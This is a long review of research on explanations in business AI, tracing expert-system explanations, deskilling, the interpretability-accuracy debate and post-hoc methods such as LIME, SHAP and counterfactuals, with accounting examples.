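Twenty people are enough to suggest how the three kinds of explanation rank, but not to measure the differences precisely. The system was also simulated. Auditors who work with a real system for months learn where it tends to go wrong, and that experience may affect them more than anything it displays. Ye and Johnson expected their results to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. They may be right, but a persuasive reason for a wrong conclusion also does the most harm in those fields, because nobody is likely to find the mistake later.

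Ye also compared ten expert auditors with ten novices. With groups that small, the usual statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.3 times the typical spread of scores within a group.

### What senior and junior insolvency accountants looked up

*The Differential Use And Effect Of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (Arnold, Clark and colleagues, 2006) had enough participants to detect a difference about a third as large. The researchers recruited 64 partners and managers and 82 less senior staff, all insolvency professionals, and gave them a complex case to judge with a fully working system.

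The system was INSOLVE. *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) describes it in more detail. Insolvency accountants take over a company in financial trouble and decide whether to close it, sell it or keep it trading. In about half of cases, they are personally liable for any losses the company makes while they run it. Researchers built INSOLVE with the help of 27 experts and validated it with 17 others.

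While the user was entering information, INSOLVE offered feedforward explanations of how the pieces of information related to each other. After it made a recommendation, it offered feedback explanations of the reasons for it. Earlier experiments had mostly used simulated systems that provided only feedback explanations.

Junior staff used more feedforward explanations, definitions and help with the early steps of the problem than partners and managers did. Partners and managers were more likely to use feedback, and they consulted more explanations of how to carry out the judgement. A single standard explanation would probably have suited neither group well.

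Participants were more likely to follow the system's recommendation when explanations were available. Among the partners and managers, the more feedback explanations they used, the more closely they followed it. The second result is harder to interpret because Arnold and colleagues let participants choose what to read. A partner who already leaned towards the recommendation may have looked for reasons to accept it.

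### Why people leave explanations unread

*The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems* (Mao and Benbasat, 2000) analysed what people said aloud as they worked with a financial analysis system. These users asked for explanations when something in the output looked odd and they had trouble making sense of it. Novices and experienced professionals differed in how much they used explanations and in how they used them. Asking when something looks odd is sensible but does not protect users from wrong advice that looks ordinary. The stock-control system that Ackoff examined had printed reports for a year without anyone at the division noticing anything odd in them.

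*Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people will not use explanations that take "too much" effort to get. It recommended that a system show explanations automatically where this would not get in the way, or put them behind a link, and that the text deal with the specific case. An auditor looking at the £200,000 balance, for example, needs an explanation about these shops rather than a general help page on doubtful debts.

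Gregor and Benbasat found that explanations matter to users when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, and when they lack knowledge they need to help solve the problem. Well-designed explanations had improved users' performance, learning and opinion of the system. Gregor and Benbasat used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to describe what makes an explanation convincing. In that model, a claim ("the balance is doubtful") rests on data ("it is 120 days overdue"), and a warrant gives the general reason why the data support the claim. A trace supplies mostly data, while a justification supplies the warrant. They expected explanations with adequate justification to lead to more trust, agreement and acceptance, which fits Ye and Johnson's result.

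However, Lacave and Díez wrote in 2004 that in practice most expert systems of the day gave even poorer explanations than MYCIN. They also cited a warning that an explanation unsuited to its reader may be worse than none.

### Accepting advice and judging it

Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, separated four things that an experiment on explanations might measure: whether people use them, whether they learn from them, what they come to think of the system, and how their judgements change. Ye and Johnson measured changes in belief. Arnold and colleagues (2006) measured which explanations people used and how closely they followed the recommendation. An auditor could score very high on that last measure by accepting every recommendation without reading it, including the wrong ones.

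In the warehouse example, a good justification of rule 2 ought to make the auditor reject the advice about the shops, but in an experiment that counts acceptance, her rejection would look like a failure of the explanation. To find out whether explanations help people judge advice, researchers have to include cases in which they know the system is wrong. Lacave and Díez argued that without explanations, users cannot reject a wrong recommendation and are reluctant to accept a right one. The acceptance results bear only on users' reluctance to accept advice, so they do not show that users relied on the systems appropriately.

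Some researchers did study whether explanations improved performance. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) reports a field experiment with 41 people using a working system for personal financial planning. People consulted more explanations when the task required them to work through the problem with the system, and those who consulted more solved the problems better. This is closer to what a manager needs to know, although careful people may both read more explanations and perform better for unrelated reasons. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations* (2006) notes that almost nobody had studied whether explanations improved how people used advice from decision-support systems, even though many studies had found that people used such advice poorly.

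### When people defer to a system

By the late 1990s the large accounting firms had nearly abandoned expert systems. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why, and to predict what would happen to people who relied on them. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022; final version 2023) restates and adds to the theory. It defines reliance as the degree to which people take a system's workings and output into account in their own decisions.

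In the theory, reliance depends on the person's experience of the task, the difficulty of the task, her familiarity with the system, and how closely the system's method matches the way an expert would think. A beginner relies on the system because she has little else to go on. An experienced person relies on it only when the problem is hard, she knows the system, and it approaches the problem much as she would. A trainee will probably accept that the shops' balance is doubtful, but a partner who has always started by telephoning the customer may ignore a system that starts by counting days. This mismatch may have been common, since O'Leary and Watkins mention a study in which auditors of computer systems generally did not reason in "if ... then" rules.

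Novices are therefore the most willing to rely on the system and the least able to check it. They may enter the wrong facts, and they cannot tell whether the answer is reasonable. Arnold and Sutton predicted that reliance would lead to better decisions when the user's expertise matched the system's, and that novices would face the greatest risk of poor decisions.

The evidence on who relies on these systems is fairly good. Sutton and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hampton set out to test all four factors and found support for three. Hampton could not test the fourth, familiarity, because every participant claimed to be highly familiar with the system. Williams found support for all four in more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments, using the number of inputs to the formula as a proxy for the difficulty of the task. In another study, novices relied much more than experts on a system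 for judging whether people were telling the truth. The experts did not use the available information about how the system worked, as one would expect from Gregor and Benbasat's point about effort.

There is also evidence that deference does harm. In an earlier experiment with insolvency professionals, a system made novices' decisions more biased and experts' decisions less biased. Seow asked people to look for weaknesses in a company's financial controls. Those whose system took them through a fixed list missed more of the weaknesses not on the list than people who had to explore for themselves. In 5.2% of all cases in a study of doctors, the doctor gave up a correct diagnosis that was missing from the system's suggestions, although more experienced doctors were less affected. A rule-based system can explain its reasons clearly and still direct attention away from whatever its rules leave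 out.

### Whether long use erodes skill

The longer-term claim is that people who rely on a system end up unable to work without it, either because experienced staff forget skills they no longer practise or because beginners never learn them. Sutton and colleagues explain the beginners' problem by describing expertise as a store of patterns built up over many cases. A trainee who fills in a form can finish a hundred cases without noticing what the bad ones had in common.

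McCall and colleagues compared two groups of management accountants. One learned with a computerised knowledge system and the other by searching printed material. The computer group did better while it had the system. Several weeks later, when neither group had any material to consult, the computer group remembered significantly less and performed worse.

Dowling and colleagues gave auditors with about six years' experience a risk-identification task to do without computer support. Those from firms whose software tightly controlled their work did much worse than those from firms with looser systems. Stuart and Prawitt found no difference between auditors from a highly formalised firm and a less formalised one on two simple tasks, but those from the highly formalised firm did significantly worse on two complex ones.

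The most direct evidence that people lose a skill they once had comes from a corporate finance department that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied. The department introduced a system that took over certain tax work from its staff. When it dropped the system a few years later, the same staff could no longer do the work competently.

Users may not notice the loss. In a case study of a large audit firm, new auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because they could complete tasks easily, while experienced colleagues doubted that the new auditors could manage without the software. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) compare the guidance these auditors received to the guidance given to assembly-line workers.

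None of this evidence is conclusive. McCall's test without materials may have favoured the group that had learned by searching for itself. Firms that choose restrictive software may also recruit and train differently, and those differences, rather than the software, may explain why their auditors were worse. The tax department is a single case. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their extended theory come from research on automated alarms and internet searches, and that nobody has tested whether the same effects occur in professional work.

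Another, more general objection is that losing a skill matters little if a machine does the job well and cheaply. Richard and Daniel Susskind argue that automation benefits society by giving more people affordable access to professional services. This is a good argument about routine calculation, but it is much weaker where a person is supposed to check the system, because she needs the fading skill to recognise a wrong answer.

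The best evidence that erosion is avoidable comes from Arnold and colleagues' 2018 study of INSOLVE. Over three days, 67 junior insolvency accountants worked through re-enacted cases using one of four versions of the system. The screen listed 25 pieces of information either alphabetically or in the way experts group them. Explanations appeared either on request or automatically, moving from definitions to traces to strategy during the training. Afterwards, each participant arranged the 25 items by how closely they were related. The researchers scored how well each arrangement matched the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.3 counts as strong agreement.

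| Average score after training | Explanations on request | Automatic explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical screen | 0.197 | 0.248 |
| Expert arrangement | 0.272 | 0.274 |

The expert arrangement had a clear effect (*p* = 0.01, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone). Automatic explanations had a weaker effect, which missed the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.10), and they added almost nothing for people who already had the expert arrangement. Participants with neither change were slightly further from the experts after the three days than before. Firms chose whichever session suited them, so the researchers could not assign people to versions at random. The score measures how people organise their knowledge, which may not carry over to the quality of their decisions, and results from three days of training may not hold over years of use.

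Both improvements depended on knowledge that the developers had taken from experts and could display on a screen. Developers of a model that learns its rules from data may have no comparable knowledge to display. Sutton and colleagues predict that experienced people who rely on AI that nobody can explain will be at greater risk of losing their skills.

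## The 2010s: models learned from data replace written rules

A person wrote each of the four rules used to judge the shops' debt to the furniture maker, so an auditor could read a rule and dispute it. In the 2010s, companies increasingly used learned models, in which an algorithm derives the rules from past records. In *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2020) point out that developers could say what output a human-made rule would produce and why, but often cannot do so for a learned model.

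### Three weights or 32,000 values

An early version of the wholesaler's system might have calculated the probability that a customer pays within the month like this:

*p* = 0.95 − 0.15*L* − 0.05*W* − 0.10*S*

*L* is how many of the customer's last three payments were late, *W* is the number of weeks the invoice is overdue, and *S* is 1 for an invoice above £5,000 and 0 otherwise. For an £8,000 invoice that is two weeks overdue, from a customer with one late payment, the answer is 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.60. The finance manager can check this on paper, object to a weight, or notice that the formula leaves out contract terms.

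Size makes a model opaque, rather than learning from data alone, since a computer may well have calculated those three weights from old invoices. If each of the 500 trees in the later version has 64 end points, an invoice goes through six yes-no tests in each tree. The software therefore applies 3,000 tests to a single invoice and adds up 500 values from a set of as many as 32,000, and no person wrote any of the tests or values.

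### How training produces the values

Suppose a company has four years of settled invoices, 80% of which customers paid within the month. The fitting procedure starts by giving every invoice a 0.8 probability of on-time payment. It then calculates the errors, which are +0.2 for each invoice paid on time and −0.8 for each invoice paid late. Next it tries many possible questions and keeps the one that best separates the positive errors from the negative ones.

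The best question might be whether the customer's last payment was late. Customers paid 60% of invoices on time when their last payment had been late and 90% when it had not, so the average errors in the two groups are −0.2 and +0.1. The procedure adds only a tenth of each correction, because large steps tend to fit chance patterns in the old records, and the estimates become 0.78 and 0.81. It then recalculates the errors, builds another tree to reduce them, and repeats these steps until it has 500 trees. Real trees use more than one question, and the software usually works on a scale that keeps the final probability between 0 and 1, but the principle is the same.

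The developer chooses the records, the number and size of the trees and the size of each step, and the procedure determines everything else. Tree 312 corrects the error left by the first 311, so a value of −0.004 at one of its end points means nothing on its own. An expert could justify the audit system's rule that a loss-making customer is short of cash, but the only justification for the −0.004 is that it reduced the error on old invoices.

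Developers test such a model on records they kept out of its training. Asatiani and colleagues studied the Danish Business Authority, the government agency that registers and supervises companies. Its staff had about 6,000 labelled documents for one model. They asked specialists whether the documents gave an accurate picture, then set some aside for testing.

### Retraining, changing data and secrecy

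A model fitted to old invoices becomes less accurate as customers change their habits. The Danish agency had this problem with fraud, because sham companies kept changing how they cheated on tax. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer records. Each tree depends on the ones before it, so a few months of new invoices can change all 500. A hotel's score may drop from 0.85 to 0.70 overnight even though it pays as it always has, and the finance manager cannot tell whether the drop reflects a real pattern among hotels or just a different way of dividing up the invoices.

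Some models keep learning from each new record, so the same input can give different outputs on different days. A case worker at the agency liked the idea of a model that would point to kinds of fraud nobody had thought of, but the developers chose models that change only when someone retrains them. These models adapt somewhat more slowly, but the developers kept control over the training data and found the outputs easier to evaluate.

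Data can make even a simple system opaque. Asatiani and colleagues describe an Australian system that calculated how much welfare recipients owed the state. The calculation was simple enough to explain, but it combined two incompatible data sources, and nobody had told the government's staff or the public about this. The system looked like a black box to people who received wrong debt claims, and they struggled to disprove the claims.

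Secrecy can do the same. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. She says that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if its owner published it. A person who cannot see the calculation also has little chance of noticing a data-entry error. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries, over half of the forms will contain an error. The share is about 73% if there are exactly 130 entries and the mistakes are independent.

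### Whether accuracy costs explainability

Many researchers accept that an organisation has to give up some accuracy to get explainability, or the reverse, but how much it gives up depends partly on what people count as explainable. The Danish developers chose gradient-boosted trees to flag suspicious new companies because the method did best in their comparison. They ruled out a neural network, a model with many layers of calculation, as too complex to explain. They regarded boosted trees as the explainable option, although the German cost experts whom Hammann and Wouters studied saw boosted trees as the opaque option.

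The Danish agency did use a neural network to check whether founding documents carried a signature. Its staff did not need the network's results explained, because they could check the page themselves. A tester found that the network would accept a picture of a wooden toy animal as a signed document, so the agency added a filter that first checks whether the image is a document. Explanations matter more for the fraud model, since a case worker can't tell at a glance whether a new company is honest. According to the lab's leader, requiring transparency has usually led to a negligible loss of performance, although this is the leader's assessment of their own choices.

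The German study is the closest look at this choice in management accounting. Hammann and Wouters worked with 40 cost experts, who averaged more than ten years of work experience but rated their knowledge of machine learning at 2 out of 7. The experts considered three models for predicting how a design change, such as a panoramic roof, would alter the cost of a car. Case-based reasoning finds similar past products and bases its estimate on their costs. Multiple linear regression is a weighted sum like the three-weight formula above. The third model was gradient boosting. Hammann and Wouters tested all three on the company's own records, told the experts the results, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7.

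| Model | Measured error (lower is better) | Perceived accuracy | Perceived explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning | 13.84 | 3.25 | 6.69 |
| Linear regression | 10.96 | 4.58 | 6.08 |
| Gradient boosting | 8.77 | 5.85 | 2.67 |

The order of the models fits the claimed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but the steps are very uneven. Moving from case-based reasoning to regression lowers error by 2.88 points and explainability by only 0.61. Moving from regression to gradient boosting lowers error by another 2.19 points and explainability by 3.41. The perceived accuracy adds little independent evidence, since the experts had just seen the measured errors.

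### When the cost experts wanted an explanation

Hammann and Wouters expected the preference to depend on task uncertainty, the gap between the information a person needs for a task and the information she has. When the gap is wide, the cost expert wants to change an assumption and see what happens, compare the estimate with last year's car, or adjust it for something the model leaves out. Hammann and Wouters call this the need to interact with the model, which is hard to do when nobody can follow how the model works.

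To test the idea, they described 16 situations to each expert, which gave 640 answers. The situations varied in five ways:

- whether the project was predictable or not
- whether the estimate was for a whole car or for a component such as the engine
- whether the car had a predecessor
- whether the estimated cost was 5% or 20% above target
- whether production was 66 or 45 months away

For every situation, the experts rated the importance of explainability against accuracy on a scale from 1 to 10, chose a model, and explained their answers in an interview.

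They chose regression in 47% of cases, case-based reasoning in 27% and gradient boosting in 26%. The average rating was 5.68, barely on the side of explainability. It was about 0.9 points higher when the cost was 20% rather than 5% over target, and about 0.9 points higher in the early phase than in the late one. An unpredictable project added 0.4 points. Estimating a whole car added 0.3, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Having a predecessor made no clear difference.

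Accuracy matters less when the estimated cost is far from the target. If the target is €20,000 and the estimate is €24,000, an error of 5% changes little, because the car is too expensive either way and the team needs to know which parts to change. If the estimate is €21,000, the same error could account for the whole gap. Several experts also saw no point in precision early on, when the design would soon change. Others required a minimum accuracy before they would consider explainability, and one rejected case-based reasoning for components because its error there was about 20%.

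The five factors together explain only 12% of the variation in the ratings. The experts chose between models but did not face the consequences of the estimates, so the study measured their preferences, not which choice led to cheaper cars or fewer mistakes. The company, which paid for the research, had little experience with machine learning. Some experts may have liked case-based reasoning because it resembled how they already worked.

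Several also wanted explanations they could use to persuade other people. One said that with a cost gap of 20% he had to "bring people on board" or they would not accept the target. This is a legitimate need, since people may ignore a figure that a controller can't defend. But a figure that is easy to defend can still be the worse estimate. The study supports using a readable model while people are still debating a design, and a more accurate one when the remaining decision depends on a small difference.

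### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin thinks people should usually refuse to trade interpretability for accuracy. She calls it a myth that the two necessarily conflict, especially for data in which each column already means something, such as age or days overdue. A chart often used to illustrate the trade-off, with opaque models high on accuracy and readable ones high on interpretability, appeared in a US defence research programme's call for proposals. Rudin notes that the chart isn't based on data and its axes have no units.

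She offers COMPAS as a counterexample. On records from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules predicted rearrest about as well. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Although a person could have written it, an algorithm found it by looking for the list that makes this total as small as possible:

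share of cases predicted wrongly + *λ* × number of rules

*λ* is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be kept. For the wholesaler, a list of five rules that gets 14% of invoices wrong scores 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19, while a list of twelve rules that gets 10% wrong scores 0.22, so the procedure keeps the shorter list. Finding the best list is computationally hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but the algorithm solved the Florida case in under a minute.

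Rudin argues that, in practice, people improve models they can read. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, with data that included accounting records of cables from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but reading the results, correcting the data and trying again improved performance significantly. Benchmarks that fix the data in advance do not measure this benefit.

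A readable model also helps people combine its output with what they know. COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not realise this. They could see the omission at once in a published model. Rudin does not think it is enough to add a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary, and any other explanation must be wrong in some cases.

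Her counterexample is less general than it seems, because rearrest is hard to predict from age and criminal record, and a complicated model has little advantage when the data contain little predictive information. She also accepts that good interpretable models take expertise and computing effort that many organisations lack. Her claim that she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box reflects only one researcher's experience, though that experience is wide.

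She considers the commercial obstacle the hardest to remove, because a supplier that charges for each prediction cannot easily charge for three rules that fit on a card. She suggests forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model does equally well, or at least requiring organisations to report how well interpretable models performed. The wholesaler could ask its supplier for those performance figures even if no law required them.

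### What the comparisons on tables of data found

Business records mostly come as tables, with a row for each invoice and a column for each fact about it. Researchers have compared models on such data for decades. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a widely used collection of datasets. The paper recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much each added complication improves performance.

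Newer interpretable models narrow the gap further. A generalised additive model replaces each weight in the wholesaler's formula with a curve. The curve for weeks overdue might stay flat for two weeks and then fall steeply, which a single weight cannot express. The software reads one value off each curve and adds the values, so the manager can inspect the whole model as a set of charts.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven models of this type with seven commonly used ones on 20 tabular datasets. They tried many settings for each model, 68,500 runs in all, so that poor tuning would not put any model at a disadvantage. They concluded that there was no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability.

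That finding rules out a general law, but there may still be a trade-off in particular cases. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of several factors. For example, large invoices to seaside hotels might be late only in January, a pattern that separate curves for size, type of customer and month cannot represent. Additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly when there is little of it, which is encouraging for an accounts department with a few thousand invoices.

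Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, such as a cost, the methods ranked fairly consistently. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models fitted by boosting, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came out on top. A developer could partly predict the ranking from the characteristics of the data. Models forced to be very short took significantly longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". Their comparison helps someone who has already decided to use an interpretable model choose one.

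These benchmarks are relevant to the German study because Hammann and Wouters did not offer their experts an additive model. Such a model might have had most of the accuracy of gradient boosting and most of the readability of regression, in which case the experts faced a harsher trade-off than necessary. But it might also have been less accurate than that, because the cost of a car depends on many combinations of parts, which additive models handle badly.

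Whether a remaining gap in accuracy matters depends on the decision. The wholesaler expects to receive £2.4 million and owes £2.3 million. If the boosted trees typically miss by £40,000 and an additive model by £45,000, the extra £5,000 will rarely change what the manager does. For a lender with millions of loans, a much smaller difference could be worth more than the salaries of everyone who has to explain the model. An additive model with 80 curves is hardly easier to understand than the trees, so Little's demand for simplicity still applies to it.

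### Accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding in finance

In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) argue that financial firms weigh more than two qualities when they make decisions about AI. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, including developers, managers and staff with internal regulatory duties. Each interviewee ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, then defended the ranking.

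Accuracy and compliance were conditions that a system had to meet before anyone would consider it. Some people ranked compliance low because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would use the system. Cost and speed mostly limited what was feasible, although a customer service team would abandon a tool that took an hour to answer. Two people at one bank said that European supervisors did not allow black-box models, including complex boosting, for decisions. A bank that believes this compares only the permitted models, so it hardly has to choose between accuracy and explainability.

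A developer worked at a bank that used an opaque model to select customers for credit cards, with unusual inputs such as how often people logged in to its app. By his account, the number of cardholders grew by 40% and the bank stayed within its risk limits. But the business team could not follow the charts he used to explain the model, because they were used to regression weights, so he had to translate the charts into descriptions they recognised. He said that if he could not communicate his work, "no one will consume it".

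The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and most of its participants worked for European institutions under strict rules. Evite and colleagues chose not to analyze the rankings statistically because 20 hand-picked people cannot show how common a view is. In the interviews, managers' need to understand a model competed with other considerations besides its accuracy.

### Limits that no explanation removes

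Both sides of this dispute assume that choosing a better or clearer model would give managers better forecasts. Heimo Losbichler and Othmar Lehner argue in *Limits of artificial intelligence in controlling and the ways forward* that the business world itself limits forecasts, however well managers understand the models.

One of their arguments uses a limit calculated by the biophysicist Hans Bremermann, who found that no computer made of matter can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. The management theorist Fredmund Malik imagined the whole Earth as a computer that had been running since the planet formed, which by Bremermann's figure would have processed roughly 10⁹² bits. He compared this capacity with the complexity of ordinary management decisions. A business with 310 features that can each be in one of two states has about 10⁹³ possible combinations,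 more than that computer could have checked.

The arithmetic rules out only perfect prediction by checking every possibility, which no forecaster attempts. The wholesaler's model ignores nearly all combinations and is still useful most months.

Their more serious argument is that an economy contains elements that nobody can see yet, such as the coronavirus before its outbreak, and elements that change on their own. A model can learn only from what someone has recorded, and the relationships in those records may not last. Managers should therefore expect patterns, not exact figures. In February 2020, the wholesaler's managers could have received a perfect explanation of the model behind their forecast and still not known that the hotels were about to close.

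Machines can take in more information than people and do not earn bonuses that could bias their forecasts. Losbichler and Lehner do not conclude that controllers should avoid machine forecasts, and they describe how the software company SAP runs the controllers' forecast and the machine's side by side. When the two differ by more than a set amount, the department has to explain why it believes its own forecast is right and the system's is wrong. A manager can help do this without understanding the model. The wholesaler's finance manager, for example, could point to the new 60-day terms. But the whole burden of proof falls on people, so someone with a well-founded but vague doubt will probably accept the machine's forecast. Their paper is conceptual and gives no figures on whether SAP's forecasts improved.

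### Zillow's house purchases

The American property website Zillow ran into such limits. In 2018 it began to buy houses from owners who wanted a quick sale, make light repairs and resell them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. It expected to lose at least $240 million more in the fourth quarter.

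Zillow's models had to estimate what a house was worth and what it would sell for three to six months later, which was harder. Earlier in 2021, prices rose faster than the company had forecast, which brought it unexpected profits, but then its forecasts proved too high. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors that Zillow could not predict prices accurately enough to make the business safe. A small error could turn a profit into a loss. If a company pays $400,000 for a house, spends $20,000 on repairs and selling costs, and sells it for the expected $430,000, it makes $10,000. If the price is 5% lower, it loses $11,500.

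It is less clear how far Zillow's staff deferred to the models. The company employed analysts to review prices, but shareholders who sued it alleged that executives, eager to buy more houses, had added to the models' prices and restricted the analysts' freedom to correct them. If that is right, managers overrode the models to meet their growth target, not because they distrusted algorithms, and stopped the people best placed to object.

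A better understanding of how the models calculated a price would probably not have saved the business, but knowing how they behaved might have limited the losses. Owners know their houses and are more likely to accept a generous offer, so a company can overpay in a way that an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal. If half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, the average error is zero. But if owners accept 40% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, two-thirds of the houses the company buys are overpriced, and it overpays by about 1.7% on average, or some $6,700 on a $400,000 house. It would lose just as much using a three-weight formula with the same errors.

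## 2016 to 2020: explanations calculated after the prediction

A company that keeps its 500 trees can still try to explain their predictions one at a time. Researchers proposed three methods for this in 2016 and 2017, and ACCA later listed all three as ways to explain a single prediction by any kind of model. In each, a program changes the facts of a case, records how the model's output changes, and builds a post-hoc explanation from the results without looking inside the model. ACCA compares this to sensitivity analysis, in which an accountant changes one assumption in a budget to see how much the profit changes.

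### LIME: a simple formula around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method is based on the observation that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply for inputs close to a single case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight.

For the wholesaler's £8,000 invoice, the software would invent several thousand variations, such as the same invoice a week less overdue or from a customer with one more late payment. It runs each variation through the 500 trees and records the probability. It then looks for a short weighted sum of three or four inputs that reproduces those probabilities as closely as possible, with the variations most like the real invoice counting most. In symbols, it chooses the simple formula *g* that makes this total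 as small as possible:

Σ *π(z)* · (*f(z)* − *g(z)*)² + *Ω(g)*

Here *f(z)* is the opaque model's output for variation *z*, *g(z)* is the simple formula's output, and *π(z)* is a weight that shrinks as the variation becomes less like the real invoice. *Ω(g)* penalises complicated formulas, as *λ* did in Rudin's rule lists. The calculation takes little computing power. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variations to explain a prediction by a model with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

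Someone has to decide how quickly the weight shrinks. Suppose the trees give a probability of 0.8 to invoices up to three weeks overdue and 0.4 to older ones, and this invoice is two weeks overdue. If only variations one to three weeks overdue count, the simple formula gives the delay no importance. If variations up to eight weeks overdue also count, the formula may show the delay as the main reason. Both formulas describe the model fairly over the range they cover.

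Ribeiro and colleagues showed that such explanations can reveal flaws that an accuracy figure does not. Their example was a model that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% of its test cases right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who read a few explanations could see that the model would fail on messages from elsewhere.

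### SHAP: dividing a forecast among its causes

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP takes the difference between one forecast and the average forecast and divides it among the facts of the case.

Imagine revealing the facts one at a time, starting from the average forecast, and noting how far the expected forecast moves at each step. The size of a step may depend on which facts are already known, so SHAP takes every possible order and averages. The credit for fact *i*, its Shapley value, is:

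*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] · [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all the facts, and the sum runs over every group *S* of facts that does not include *i*. *f*(*S*) is the average forecast when only the facts in *S* are known, and |*S*| is the number of facts in *S*. 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

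Suppose a small firm forecasts its monthly receipts, and the average forecast is £100,000. The forecast is £80,000 given only that a large customer is late paying, £110,000 given only that it is quarter-end, and £70,000 given both. The two facts can be added in either order, and each order counts for half.

| Order | Effect of the late customer | Effect of quarter-end |
|---|---|---|
| Late customer first | 100 to 80: −20 | 80 to 70: −10 |
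| Quarter-end first | 110 to 70: −40 | 100 to 110: +10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −30 | 0 |

The finance manager's screen would show a forecast of 70, with −30 for the late customer and 0 for quarter-end. The 0 appears because quarter-end raises the forecast by 10 in one order and lowers it by 10 in the other, and the two movements cancel out. The screen would also show 0 if the model ignored quarter-end, and the manager would probably conclude that it does.

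The mistake can cost her money. Suppose one month in three is a quarter-end, and the customer is late one month in five, whether or not it is a quarter-end. The following forecasts would then produce all four averages above.

| | Ordinary month | Quarter-end |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays on time | 97.5 | 120 |
| Customer is late | 85 | 70 |

Next month is an ordinary month. If the customer is late again, a manager who trusts the zero will expect another 70 and may borrow £15,000 more than the model's forecast would justify. If the customer pays on time at the next quarter-end, the manager will expect the average of 100, but the model's forecast is 120.

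Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only credits of this additive kind that meet three conditions. First, the credits add up to the difference between the forecast and the average, as −30 and 0 do here. Second, a fact that is absent gets no credit. Third, if someone changes the model so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other facts are known, its credit does not fall. These conditions do not prevent the manager from misreading the zero.

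### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the answer

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have needed to be different for the model to give another answer. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that it would have offered the loan if she earned £45,000. She learns nothing else about the model, but she can try to earn more, or dispute the decision if the bank has her income wrong.

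Usually several such statements are true at once. The wholesaler's early formula gave the £8,000 invoice a payment probability of 0.60. If the firm treats 0.70 or more as safe, any one of these changes would have been enough: the customer had no late payments (0.75), the invoice was not yet overdue (0.70), or it was for £5,000 or less (0.70). Wachter and colleagues favour small changes but recognise that the smallest is not always the most useful, because some facts are easier to change than others. They suggest offering a varied set of statements.

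The sales team could exploit the last statement about the invoice by splitting the £8,000 into two invoices of £4,000. Each would pass as safe, although the customer would be no more likely to pay.

### Explanations of the model, not of the business

Splitting the invoice works because a counterfactual describes how the model responds to an input, not how the input affects the customer. Wachter and colleagues say that such statements describe only what the decision-maker believes, which need not match reality. They give the example of someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. "If you had been born in March, I would have trusted you less" would accurately explain that person's trust, even though the belief behind it is silly.

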